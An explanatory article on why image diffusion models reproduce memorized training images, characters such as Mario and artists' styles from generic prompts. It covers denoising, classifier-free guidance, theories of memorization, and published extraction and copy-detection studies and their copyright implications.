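# How image generators reproduce memorized characters and styles from generic prompts

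## What counts as unintended reproduction

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture, which sometimes shows a character the user never named. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produce Mario, the Nintendo character.

Reproduction is "unintended" when the user didn't mean to get the character, though the developer may know that it happens. A user who types "Mario" wants Mario, knows that somebody owns the character, and can decide what to do with the picture. A user who types "videogame, plumber" may want only a generic plumber for a game and get Mario anyway. That user will at least notice Mario, but may not notice a minor character. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a benchmark study from Sony AI, Hoag, Modas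 and colleagues (2026) expect lesser-known material to slip into published work more easily for this reason. Such prompts are also harder for the company running the generator to catch, because a scan for the word "Mario" won't flag a prompt that doesn't contain it.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most research on the problem concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes them as nothing more than image denoisers.

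Training starts from a large set of captioned images, 160 million of them in the case of Stable Diffusion, the open model that Nasr and colleagues studied most closely. At each training step the software picks an image $x$, draws random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ sets the proportions of image and noise. It falls from 1 at time-step 0, when the image is clean, to 0 at the last time-step, when only noise remains. The denoising network receives the noisy image $x'$, the time-step $t$ and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

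The denoising network cannot use a caption as plain text, so a second network, the text encoder, first converts the words into lists of numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, describes feeding these numbers into the denoising network through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the image draw more heavily on some words than on others. The encoder can convert two phrases with no words in common into similar numbers, which He and colleagues suspect is one way a description can have the same effect as a name.

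The software starts each picture from pure noise, determined by a number called the random seed. The network predicts the noise in the image, the software removes some of it, and the cycle repeats, 50 times in the tests that Hoag and colleagues ran on open models. The same prompt with a different seed normally produces a different picture, so a tester who looks at one picture has seen only one sample of what the prompt can produce.

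One more setting matters, because several remedies work through it. Left to itself, the network often follows the prompt only loosely. Guidance pushes the picture harder towards the prompt, and the usual formula comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z, c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

- $z$ is the noisy image at the current step, and $c$ is the prompt in encoded form.
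- $\theta$ stands for the network's trained weights.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z, c)$ is the network's noise prediction when it has the prompt.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z)$ is its prediction for the same noisy image without the prompt. The software puts an empty placeholder where the prompt would go.
- $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w = 0$ the second term vanishes and the ordinary prediction remains.
- $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z, c)$ is the combined prediction, which the sampler uses in place of the ordinary one.

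A single network can make both predictions because training withholds the caption from a random share of the examples.

*Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) uses a second form of the formula, which starts with the prediction made without the prompt and adds a multiple of the difference the prompt makes. The two forms agree if the multiple equals $1 + w$. Software for open models usually follows the second form, so the "guidance scale" of 7.5 in Hoag and colleagues' tests would be $w = 6.5$ in Ho and Salimans's notation. Guidance exaggerates whatever the prompt contributes. For example, if the network predicts 0.3 at one point of the image without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the combined prediction is 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.8, far beyond either.

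Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces variety. If most of the pictures a model associates with "videogame, plumber" show the same man, stronger guidance would probably make it generate other plumbers less often.

### Copies, characters and styles

The word "reproduction" covers at least three different results, and a test for one of them can miss the others completely.

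A near-exact copy matches one training image almost pixel for pixel, or in composition. Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, and got an image nearly identical to a photograph of her in the training set. They measured the distance between images as the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance for this pair was 0.031. They also asked for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a clear likeness, but the four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away, so under their definition the model had not memorized it. They call the definition intentionally conservative, and point out that a new, recognizable picture of a real person could still do harm.

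The Obama picture is a recognizable reproduction, meaning that viewers identify a known character, logo or person in it, whether or not it matches any one training image. Reproductions of cartoon characters are usually of this kind. A generator can show Mario running, sitting or waving, at any size and against any background, even if no training image contains that pose. A pixel comparison would classify nearly all such pictures as new. He and colleagues therefore ask whether the figure is so similar to an existing character that one would recognize it as that character. The person or model that makes this judgment is called the detector.

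Recognition tests, in contrast, miss a perfect copy of an obscure stock photograph because it contains no one the detector can recognize. A tester can find Mario just by knowing what he looks like, but establishing a near-exact copy requires comparing the output with the training images, which the makers of commercial generators rarely release.

Testers checking for a copied style have no single source image or character to look for, since a picture can imitate an illustrator's style while showing a subject she never drew. They have to compare the picture with her work as a whole, and ideally with her contemporaries' work too, because much of what looks like her own style may belong to a genre. The answer is a matter of degree. In *Elements of Style*, an article on copyright and generative AI, Sobel argues that the word "style" itself causes confusion. He considers the slogan that nobody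 can copyright style meaningless at best and more likely wrong, because the law protects some of what people call style. He also rejects the idea that copies of artworks can be sorted into "mechanical" and "intellectual" ones. If he is right, there are no sharp boundaries between copy, character and style, and testers draw them because they need something definite to measure. For example, a cartoon character drawn exactly as her studio draws her is a case of both character and style.

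Strictly, "memorization" refers to near-exact copying. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) count a piece of training data as memorized when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. An image of Mario in a new pose does not necessarily meet that definition. People still speak of "memorized characters", which is harmless as long as nobody infers that every generated Mario is copied from a particular training image.

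### Three kinds of prompt

Cooper and Grimmelmann also distinguish between a user who deliberately causes a model to produce a copy and a model that produces one whatever the user intended. Testers cannot observe what users intend, so studies of characters use the wording of the prompt as a proxy for intent.

A named prompt contains the name of the character, artist or work. An indirect prompt is meant to describe a particular character without naming it. A generic prompt is one that an ordinary user might write with no particular character or artist in mind. Indirect and generic prompts can look alike, and published work often does not distinguish them. *AMCR* (2025), a framework for assessing copyright risk in generative models, gives "Plumber with a red hat and blue suspenders pants" as an example of a general prompt. Few people would describe a plumber that way unless they were thinking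 of Mario, so the prompt is indirect by the definitions above.

The same confusion affects larger studies. Hoag and colleagues present their indirect prompts as a model of inadvertent use, meaning everyday work by people who aren't seeking protected content. But they produced those prompts by giving a language model the character's name, category and origin and telling it to describe the character without the name. For Wonder Woman, the resulting keywords include "golden lasso, tiara, amazonian armor, red and blue bodysuit, star emblem", a list nobody would write by accident. Elsewhere, they more accurately describe the indirect prompts as simulating attempts to get past safeguards.

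Some of these prompts are close to generic because they describe their target too loosely to identify it. The short description of the actor Daniel Craig, for example, mentions a tall, lean man with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which would fit many other actors. So a single "indirect" score can mix prompts that clearly identify their target with prompts that barely narrow it down.

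A more convincing generic prompt comes from *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), Warner Bros. Discovery's copyright complaint against the image service. The company alleges that "classic comic book superhero battle" returns Superman, Batman and Flash. A person could easily type those words and want only a fight between people in capes. But this is still an allegation, and the company chose the prompt and the few pictures it presents, so they don't show how often the prompt returns these characters.

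Anybody might type "videogame, plumber", so the prompt is generic. But He and colleagues look for such keywords by starting from a character, having a language model list words that describe the character, and ranking those words by how likely they seem to trigger it. This method can prove that short, innocent-looking triggers exist, but it doesn't measure how often real users hit one. Measuring that would require collecting prompts from people who had no character in mind and counting how many reproduced one anyway. Scores from indirect prompts are a poor substitute and probably run high, because the people who wrote those prompts packed them with identifying detail.

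### What the model could still produce

Users of a commercial service seldom deal with a model alone, because the service may rewrite a prompt, refuse it, or check the finished picture and withhold it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the safety documentation for one such service, lists safeguards at both the prompt and the image layers. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier ChatGPT Images 2.0, its thinking mode can also use live web search data, so a familiar figure in one of its pictures may come from the search rather than the model's training.

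Retained capability is what a model could still generate without its filters and prompt changes. The idea draws mostly on Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that memorization is in the model from the moment of training and that a copy in the output is a result of it. The design of the surrounding system then determines whether the copy appears. Retained capability is broader than memorization because it includes Mario in a new pose as well as the stored photograph. It is also a matter of probability, since a model may draw a character for one seed in three or one in ten thousand.

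When a service never returns Mario, an outsider cannot tell whether its model is unable to draw him or draws him constantly and a filter blocks every image. Hoag and colleagues use "model" to mean the whole deployed system when they test private services, so their results for those eleven services cannot separate the two possibilities. They also ran three models with openly available weights on their own machines, and these refused nothing. When anyone can download the weights, users can get more or less whatever the model is able to draw.

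One remaining question is how to measure reproduction, since copies, characters and styles need different tests and prompt wording can determine the score. The other is whether blocking outputs is enough if the model can still produce the material.

On the second question, researchers disagree about what the goal should be. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that outputs are what matter. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but has a certified guarantee against revealing it to one that never trained on the data but may reveal it anyway, partly because generative models have reproduced copyrighted content that was never explicitly part of their training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) agree in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing images from the training data guarantees nothing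 about a model's outputs, but they consider output suppression necessarily imperfect too.

The company that runs an image generator also decides whether to block particular characters. Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that Midjourney at first blocked its video tool from animating many pictures of Warner's characters, then removed the restriction and advertised "fewer blocked jobs". Removing such a block takes no retraining, because the block doesn't change what the model can generate.

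## Why models reproduce what they were trained on

A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Real models mostly produce new images, so an explanation of memorization has to cover both what usually keeps them from copying and why they sometimes copy anyway.

### What a perfect fit would produce

During training the network sees a noisy image and predicts the noise. That amounts to predicting the clean image, which is what remains when the noise is gone. But many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the candidates, each weighted by how probable it is, and with a finite training set the only candidates are the training images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, write this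 as:

$$f_{\text{emp}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(y;\, x_i, \sigma^2 I)\, x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(y;\, x_i, \sigma^2 I)}$$

- $y$ is the noisy image, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise.
- $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training images.
- $\mathcal{N}(y;\, x_i, \sigma^2 I)$ is the probability density of getting $y$ by adding noise to $x_i$. It is proportional to $e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$, so it falls quickly with distance.
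- $f_{\text{emp}}(y)$ is the predicted clean image.

The best prediction is an average of the training images, with the nearest ones weighted most heavily. The formula omits the factor that scales down the image before noise is added, which doesn't affect the argument.

Suppose the training set holds two images of one pixel each, black (0) and white (1), and the noisy pixel is 0.6. With noise of strength 1, either image could easily have produced that value. The prediction gives black a weight of 0.475 and white a weight of 0.525, so it comes out at 0.525, a mid-grey. With noise of strength 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of white, and the prediction is white to within a ten-thousandth. Adding pixels has a similar effect. If each image had 100 pixels and the noisy ones averaged 0.6, the odds would be about 22,000 to 1 even at strength 1. Sampling runs from strong noise to almost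 none, so it may pass through grey, but it ends on black or white.

The same happens with real images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the perfect denoiser recreates training images unless their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which would take far more images than anyone has. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model that memorizes its training images perfectly cannot also produce new ones. Image classifiers differ because they can fit their training labels perfectly and still do well on new pictures.

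### Why most pictures are new anyway

Training evidently stops short of the perfect fit, and Bonnaire and colleagues measured by how much. They trained a U-Net, a common type of denoising network, on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces, without captions and reduced to 32 by 32 grayscale pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and counted a picture as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

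In networks trained on pictures of faces, picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per face in the training set, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and 2.5 million for 8,192. With 32,768 faces, the network still did about as well on unseen faces as on its training faces after 11 million steps. Stopping training after quality levels off but before copying begins gives good pictures without copies, and a larger training set lengthens that interval.

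Larger training sets delayed copying even when the network saw each face equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by also training on the entire set at every step, so that each face got the same number of viewings in a large set as in a small one. They attribute the delay to neural networks' tendency to learn smooth functions first. At low noise, the perfect denoiser is a very jagged function because it has to jump to whichever training image is nearest. For a long time the network therefore follows a smooth approximation that hardly depends on which particular faces were in the set.

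These networks were small, with 1 to 16 million parameters, and the main experiments used a simpler optimizer than most diffusion models do. Wider networks also started copying earlier, so the figure of 300 steps per face doesn't carry over to a commercial generator. The linear growth looks more robust, since Marion and Wu also found it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and credit Favero and colleagues with finding it independently.

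Marion and Wu also survey rival explanations for why models don't always reproduce their training images. Some researchers argue that the network is too small to store so large a training set. Others point to the training process, which may end too early to reach a perfect fit or take steps too large to settle into one. Still others point to the architecture, since networks that process images locally and treat every position alike may be more likely to produce new combinations than stored pictures.

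Marion and Wu consider it "largely resolved" that training time explains why large models don't memorize. They think researchers should now ask what a model learns before memorization begins. They especially doubt mathematical arguments from capacity, because standard networks have enough capacity to memorize. In their experiments, larger training sets delayed memorization and improved the pictures. Larger networks also improved the pictures but brought memorization forward, so a simple ratio of network size to data can't account for both effects. They kept the architecture fixed, so their experiments provide little evidence about its role, and they aren't certain that their findings hold at larger scale.

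They also found that the usual scores of picture quality, which compare a group of generated pictures with a group of real ones, were nearly the same against training images as against unseen images, even once the network was copying. A developer who watches only such a score won't notice memorization.

"Largely resolved" seems right for a training set as a whole but not for individual images. Stable Diffusion was trained on 160 million images and still returned a near-exact copy of one photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained networks on between 10 and 100,000 images from the ImageNet photo collection. They found that the shift from copying to producing new pictures was gradual, spanning more than a tenfold range of training-set sizes. To fit this result, they assumed that a network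 memorizes some parts of the data more easily than others.

### Which images a model memorizes

Duplicates are the clearest case, since an image that occurs 100 times in the training set contributes 100 identical terms to the formula for the perfect denoiser. If the black image in the example occurred 100 times and the white one once, the prediction at noise strength 1 would drop from 0.525 to 0.011, which is almost black.

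Real networks don't reach the perfect denoiser, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in a two-layer network simple enough to analyse exactly. When the training images form well-separated clusters, the training objective has a solution that gives each cluster its own block of weights, built from the main directions in that cluster's images. A cluster of many different faces has many directions, so the weights capture what the faces have in common and how they vary. A cluster of one photograph repeated many times has a single direction, the photograph itself, so the weights store the photograph. The same network can therefore memorize one part of its data and generalize on the rest, which Zhang and colleagues call a hybrid regime. When they examined trained weights directly, they found that a network trained on five faces had stored the faces themselves, while one trained on 10,000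 had not.

Duplicating an image increases its share of the training loss, which plausibly causes the model to memorize it earlier, just as a smaller training set does. Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues likewise found, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, that duplicated images are easier to extract. This is compatible with the statement by Bonnaire and colleagues that memorization is not due to repetition, because they ruled out only the explanation that larger sets delay copying by showing the model each image fewer times.

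Diffusion models can still memorize training examples when the data contains no duplicates. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 20,000 distinct strings of symbols from an artificial grammar that allows about 6.4 billion. The networks first reproduced strings built from common parts. The researchers then trained a network on 10,000 celebrity faces and estimated how typical each face was from 40 labelled attributes, such as "bald". Again, the network copied typical faces earlier than unusual ones. Before it copied whole faces, it overproduced common features, which the researchers identify with the bland output people call "slop".

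The opposite result would have been just as plausible, because outliers are hard to predict and so account for much of the error that remains late in training. Several studies of language models have also found rare texts overrepresented among memorized ones. Zhang and colleagues likewise predict memorization where data are scarce, but by scarcity they mean a shortage of distinct images in one neighbourhood, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measure how common an image's features are. An image can have common features and few close neighbours, so the two results are compatible, though it isn't clear which effect matters more for images scraped from the web.

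### What the prompt adds

Most of the experiments above used no captions. Given a caption, the perfect denoiser averages only over the training images with that caption. If only one image has it, the denoiser outputs that image at every noise level, even when the input is pure noise.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, turn this into a step-by-step account of how a copy comes out. They assume that the network's predictions are the best possible ones and stay within fixed bounds. If the training loss on an image and its caption is low enough, the prediction made with the prompt will probably match the image at the very first denoising step. The prediction made without the prompt is then still close to $\mu$, the average of all training images. Guidance of strength $g$ combines the two into roughly

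$$\mu + g\,(x^\star - \mu)$$

where $x^\star$ is the memorized image. In other words, guidance multiplies everything that sets this image apart from the average. The result feeds into the next step, where it can influence even the prediction made without the prompt. If both predictions match the image by the last step, so does the finished picture, because $g\,x^\star + (1-g)\,x^\star = x^\star$ at any guidance strength.

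*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) reviews earlier work on which parts of a prompt lead a model to reproduce training images. Somepalli and colleagues found that very specific captions are a major cause. Wen and colleagues traced copies to a few "trigger tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Ren and colleagues found that, for memorized prompts, the cross-attention layers concentrate on such tokens instead of spreading attention over the prompt.

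Kim and No's finding concerns how Stable Diffusion 1.4 handles short prompts. Its text encoder, CLIP, takes 77 tokens, and when a prompt is shorter, the software fills the remaining places with copies of the token that marks the end of the text. CLIP's training directly optimizes only the output for this end token, which comes to summarize the whole prompt. The denoising network therefore receives dozens of near-identical summaries of a ten-word prompt.

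Kim and No tested whether this matters on 458 prompts that each reliably return one particular training image. They blanked out different parts of the encoded prompt and compared the new picture with the original, using a copy-detection score on which anything above 0.5 counts as a match. Blanking only the end token left the picture almost unchanged, with a score of 0.95. Blanking all the words lowered the score to 0.42, which is still quite similar. Blanking the padding lowered it to 0.07, a completely different picture. Trigger tokens can still matter, because changing a word before encoding changes the summary held in the end token and its copies, which carry most of the word's influence after encoding.

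Stable Diffusion 2.1 fills the empty places in a prompt with a neutral token and rarely returns exact copies. Kim and No consider the new padding the main reason, while others had credited the removal of duplicates from the training data. Comparing version 2.1 with an earlier version can't settle this, because 2.1 also has a different text encoder. The blanking experiments are better evidence because they change one thing at a time within a single model. But they cover only near-exact copies, and the padding may matter less for a familiar character in a new pose.

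### How many images imitation takes

Recognizable people and styles need a different kind of measurement, because no single training image is the source. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, set out to find how many training images of a person or style a model needs before it can imitate them. Training a series of models on different numbers of Van Goghs would measure this directly, but they estimate that it could cost $10 million for one artist. Instead, they used existing Stable Diffusion models and compared people and styles that appear in the training data at different frequencies.

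They chose 400 names in each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles. For each name, they searched the captions of the training data for matching images. Only about 60% of these images showed the person or style, so they used a recognition model to discard the rest. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name from five prompts, such as "A painting in the style of X", and scored their similarity to the training images. They sorted the names by number of training images and used a standard statistical method to find the point where the scores jump.

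| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

These thresholds go as low as 112 images for art styles, so 200 isn't a safe lower limit, although Verma and colleagues summarize the range as 200 to 600 and conclude that models cannot imitate anything that occurs fewer than 200 times. Human judges mostly agreed with the thresholds. For celebrities, ratings from 15 people matched the thresholds' predictions 82.5% of the time. For art styles the figure was 95%, but that came from one expert looking at 20 styles.

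The number of images under a person's name doesn't fully predict how well a model imitates them. The actor Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images under that name, yet the model imitated her far better than it did people with similar counts. Another 12,177 images carried the spelling "Thandie Newton", which the text encoder converts into nearly the same numbers, so a model can learn a face under one wording and produce it under another. Cacee Cobb had 706 images, but the model imitated her poorly, probably because she appears alone in just six of them. Her case conflicts with the method's assumption that every image of a person contributes equally. Politicians' lower threshold is also consistent with solo pictures mattering more, since they had about twice as many of them as celebrities.

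Every prompt named the person or style, and none of the four groups consisted of cartoon characters. The thresholds therefore give an idea of when naming a subject in the prompt starts to work. A character as widely pictured as Mario is presumably far above them, but this doesn't explain why he appears when the prompt doesn't name him.

### Why a generic prompt returns one character

A generic prompt fits many training images, but they may not be very varied. Suppose most of the pictures that fit "videogame, plumber" show Mario, perhaps because captions often use those words alongside his name. A model that has learned this distribution accurately will then mostly draw Mario. It doesn't need a stored copy of any picture to do this. Stopping training early prevents near-exact copies, but it wouldn't stop the model from drawing Mario, because the model is generalizing as intended from examples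 that mostly show one character.

Characters have an advantage not only because they appear in many training images but also because they always look the same. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, studied prompts that combine two things, such as "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for which Stable Diffusion draws the castle and usually leaves out the coaster. Photographs of the castle look alike, while coasters vary widely in shape and colour. To test whether this uniformity was the cause, they trained the model on three landmarks labelled with a made-up word, using sets of 120 photographs that ranged from very similar to fairly varied. The more alike the photographs were, the more the landmark tended to crowd out everything else in the prompt.

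Jeong and Lee also found that in 253 of 300 such prompts, the dominant thing's token already received the most attention at the first denoising step in the layers they examined. They had picked the 300 prompts because one thing dominated, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. The prompts also named the castle or character, but it is still reasonable to expect a similar imbalance with generic prompts, because Mario's cap and moustache hardly vary while other plumbers have little in common.

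Guidance can then turn a modest majority into near-certainty. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) gives the idealized distribution that guidance would ideally sample from:

$$p_\gamma(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\; p(x)^{1-\gamma}$$

Here $p(x \mid c)$ is the probability of picture $x$ given prompt $c$, $p(x)$ is its probability without the prompt, and $\gamma$ is the guidance scale. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Say that a prompt produces either the character or some other plumber, with a 60% chance of the character. Without the prompt, the two are equally likely. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the odds in favour of the character are

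$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{7.5} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.5}\right)^{-6.5} = 1.5^{7.5} \approx 21$$

or about 95%. A user who generated ten pictures would get the character in nine or ten of them.

How often a character appears depends heavily on how likely it was without the prompt, because guidance amplifies only the difference the prompt makes. If the character had a 60% chance both with and without the prompt, guidance would leave it at 60%. If its chance were 70% without the prompt and 60% with it, guidance would amplify that drop and cut its chance to about 8%. So a character's share of the matching training images isn't enough to predict how often it will appear.

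Real guidance only approximates this formula. *What does guidance do?* (2024) gives a simple case where their results differ. If every picture either fits a prompt completely or doesn't fit it at all, the formula gives the same distribution at every guidance strength, because raising 1 or 0 to a power changes nothing. In practice, stronger guidance still makes the pictures less varied. This happens because the sampler applies guidance to noisy images at every step, and images that are easy to tell apart when clean overlap when they are noisy.

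In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly what guidance does in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, guidance exaggerates distinctive features and makes the pictures more like a single typical one, but only up to a limit. They observed a similarly limited loss of variety in large image models. For a real generator, the share of pictures showing the character could therefore be well above or below 95%, and the only way to find out is to generate many pictures and count.

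## Testing for near-exact copies of training images

To prove that a model has memorized an image, a tester has to make the model generate the image and match the output to the original. Generating pictures at random would be very slow, since most of them are new. Carlini and colleagues developed the best-known way to narrow the search and tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023.

### The extraction procedure

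1. Choose captions of heavily duplicated training images, because the model is far more likely to have memorized these. Comparing all the training images pixel by pixel would have taken too much computing, so Nasr and colleagues used CLIP to reduce each image to 512 numbers and looked for images with similar numbers. They kept the 350,000 most duplicated images and used their captions as prompts.
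2. Generate 500 pictures from each caption with different seeds, which makes 175 million pictures in all. They took fewer and larger denoising steps than usual, which made the pictures worse but sped up the work about tenfold.
3. Look for pictures that repeat. A picture that keeps appearing with different seeds is probably a stored one. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were all nearly identical to one another, a number they had tuned by hand to limit false alarms.
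4. Compare the flagged pictures with the training images. They counted a picture as a copy if its pixel distance from the original was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. They also checked the 1,000 most promising pictures by eye.

Anyone with suitable captions can look for repeated outputs, even on a closed service. But choosing the most duplicated captions and confirming that the outputs are copies both require access to the training set.

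### Why plain pixel distance misleads

Plain pixel distance averages over the whole image, so two pictures with the same grey background can count as close even if they show different things. To find repeats, Nasr and colleagues therefore cut each picture into 16 square tiles, measured the distance between corresponding tiles, and kept only the largest:

$$d_{\text{tiled}}(a, b) = \max_{1 \le k \le 16} \ell_2(a_k, b_k)$$

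Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the $k$-th tiles of the two pictures, and $\ell_2$ is the plain distance. Suppose two product photographs are identical in 15 of the 16 tiles, and the remaining tiles, which show the products, are 0.4 apart. The plain distance is $0.4/\sqrt{16} = 0.1$, which is low enough to count as a copy, but the tiled distance is 0.4, which is too high.

Small images caused a different problem. Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 models without captions on CIFAR-10 photographs, and here even a strict limit of 0.05 flagged almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes. Any two blue skies are close. They therefore tested whether a generated picture $\hat{x}$ was unusually close to one training image $x$:

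$$\ell(\hat{x}, x) = \frac{\ell_2(\hat{x}, x)}{0.5 \times \text{average distance from } \hat{x} \text{ to its 50 nearest training images}}$$

One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about the same distance from many others, which gave it a score of around 2. Another generated picture, which was a real copy, was 0.07 from its nearest training image and more than 0.2 from almost all the others, so its score was 0.7 or less.

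### How many copies they found

| Model and target | Attempts | Copies | Attempts per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, most duplicated images | 350,000 captions | 107 | about 3,300 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, most unusual images | 10,000 captions | 0 | – |
| Imagen, most duplicated images | 1,000 captions | 23 | 43 |
| Imagen, most unusual images | 500 captions | 3 | 167 |
| 16 small CIFAR-10 models | 1,048,576 pictures | 1,280 | about 820 |

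Of the 107 copies from Stable Diffusion, 94 met the distance limit and 13 were found by eye. The preprint by Nasr and colleagues gave the total as 109, and other work still repeats that number. Most of the copies (58%) were photographs of a recognizable person, and the rest were mainly products for sale, logos and posters.

Imagen is a larger Google model that the public could not download. Nasr and colleagues conclude that it memorizes much more than Stable Diffusion, but the rates of 2.3% for Imagen and 0.03% for Stable Diffusion exaggerate the difference. They tried only the 1,000 most duplicated captions on Imagen, whereas the 350,000 they tried on Stable Diffusion included many that were less duplicated. The unusual images allow a fairer comparison, which also suggests that Imagen memorizes more. It reproduced three of them, none of which had duplicates in its training set.

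Both sides in copyright lawsuits have cited these numbers. Carlini (2025), one of the study's lead authors, objects to many of these uses in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*. One court filing divided the 109 copies by 175 million generated pictures, which gives a rate of about 1 in 1.6 million. Carlini says the right denominator is 350,000, because the 500 pictures per caption were repetitions of one experiment. Getty Images cited the study against the developer of Stable Diffusion, but Carlini points out that the study found no copied Getty pictures.

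He considers even the corrected rate potentially misleading. He and his colleagues were studying privacy, so they looked for things like faces rather than art, chose prompts to bring out the worst case, and reported only a lower bound on what the model had memorized. A search designed around copyright might have found a much higher rate. He thinks lawyers can conclude only that models sometimes output training data. This refutes a developer's claim that its model cannot reproduce any training image, but it doesn't establish that the model reproduces a particular plaintiff's work.

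The rate of 1 in 3,300 is a worst case. It is probably too high for an ordinary caption, because the captions came from the most duplicated images. The total of 107 is a lower bound and probably undercounts what the whole model can reproduce, because the search covered a small part of the training set and counted only near-exact copies.

### Starting from sampled captions

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) drew 9,000 captions at random from a subset of Stable Diffusion's training data, rather than looking for duplicated images. They generated one picture from each caption and searched 12 million training images for the closest match. They also defined copying more broadly, counting a picture if any object in its foreground or background appears identically in a training image.

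Pixel distance is an unreliable test for copying because a copied object, such as a sofa, may appear in a different part of the picture. The researchers instead used SSCD, a network trained for copy detection, which converts an image into a list of numbers that changes little after cropping or recolouring. Two images are scored by how similar their lists are, with 1 for identical images. In preliminary tests on artificial copies, SSCD scored 99.9 out of 100 at retrieving the originals when half of the image was copied, but only about 67 when the copy was a single object pasted into another scene.

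About 170 of the 9,000 pictures (1.88%) scored above 0.5 against some training image, and Somepalli and colleagues saw significant copying among them. No picture matched the training image whose caption was used as its prompt, but certain phrases led the generator to reproduce other training images. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time, whatever the artwork was supposed to show.

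This study's 1.88% and the extraction study's 0.03% measure different things, so they don't show that this study found 60 times as much copying. The 1.88% estimates how often a single picture generated from a sampled training caption contains something copied. The 0.03% is the share of heavily duplicated captions that repeatedly produce a near-exact copy of a whole training image. A picture that copies a sofa from a training image but places a new painting above it would count towards the first figure but usually not the second.

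The 1.88% figure could also be too low or too high. The search covered only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so it must have missed copies of the rest. But Somepalli and colleagues note that training captions may contain more of these trigger phrases than ordinary prompts do, so the rate for ordinary prompts may be lower.

### Exact copies and template copies

The sofa is an example of what *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) calls a template copy, in which the model reproduces most of a training image but varies one fixed region. Online shops produce many images that differ only in one region, for example by showing the same room with carpets in different colours. To confirm a template copy, Webster searched the training set for the nearest image, masked the region that varied, and then measured the distance between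 the two images.

Webster also found a way to search with much less computation. Memorized prompts tend to give a sharp picture after a single denoising step, when other prompts still give a blur. He used this difference to narrow two million captions down to 30,000 before generating any full pictures.

He found 71 exact copies and 45 template copies in Stable Diffusion 1, plus 37 cases where a caption produced an exact copy of an image paired with a different caption. In Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data, he found 4 exact copies and 21 template copies. Kim and No credit the new padding with most of the drop in exact copies. Removing duplicates may not help much with templates, because the software doesn't detect two shop photographs with different carpets as duplicates. He also got 2 exact and 8 template copies from Midjourney v4 by entering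 around 100 prompts by hand.

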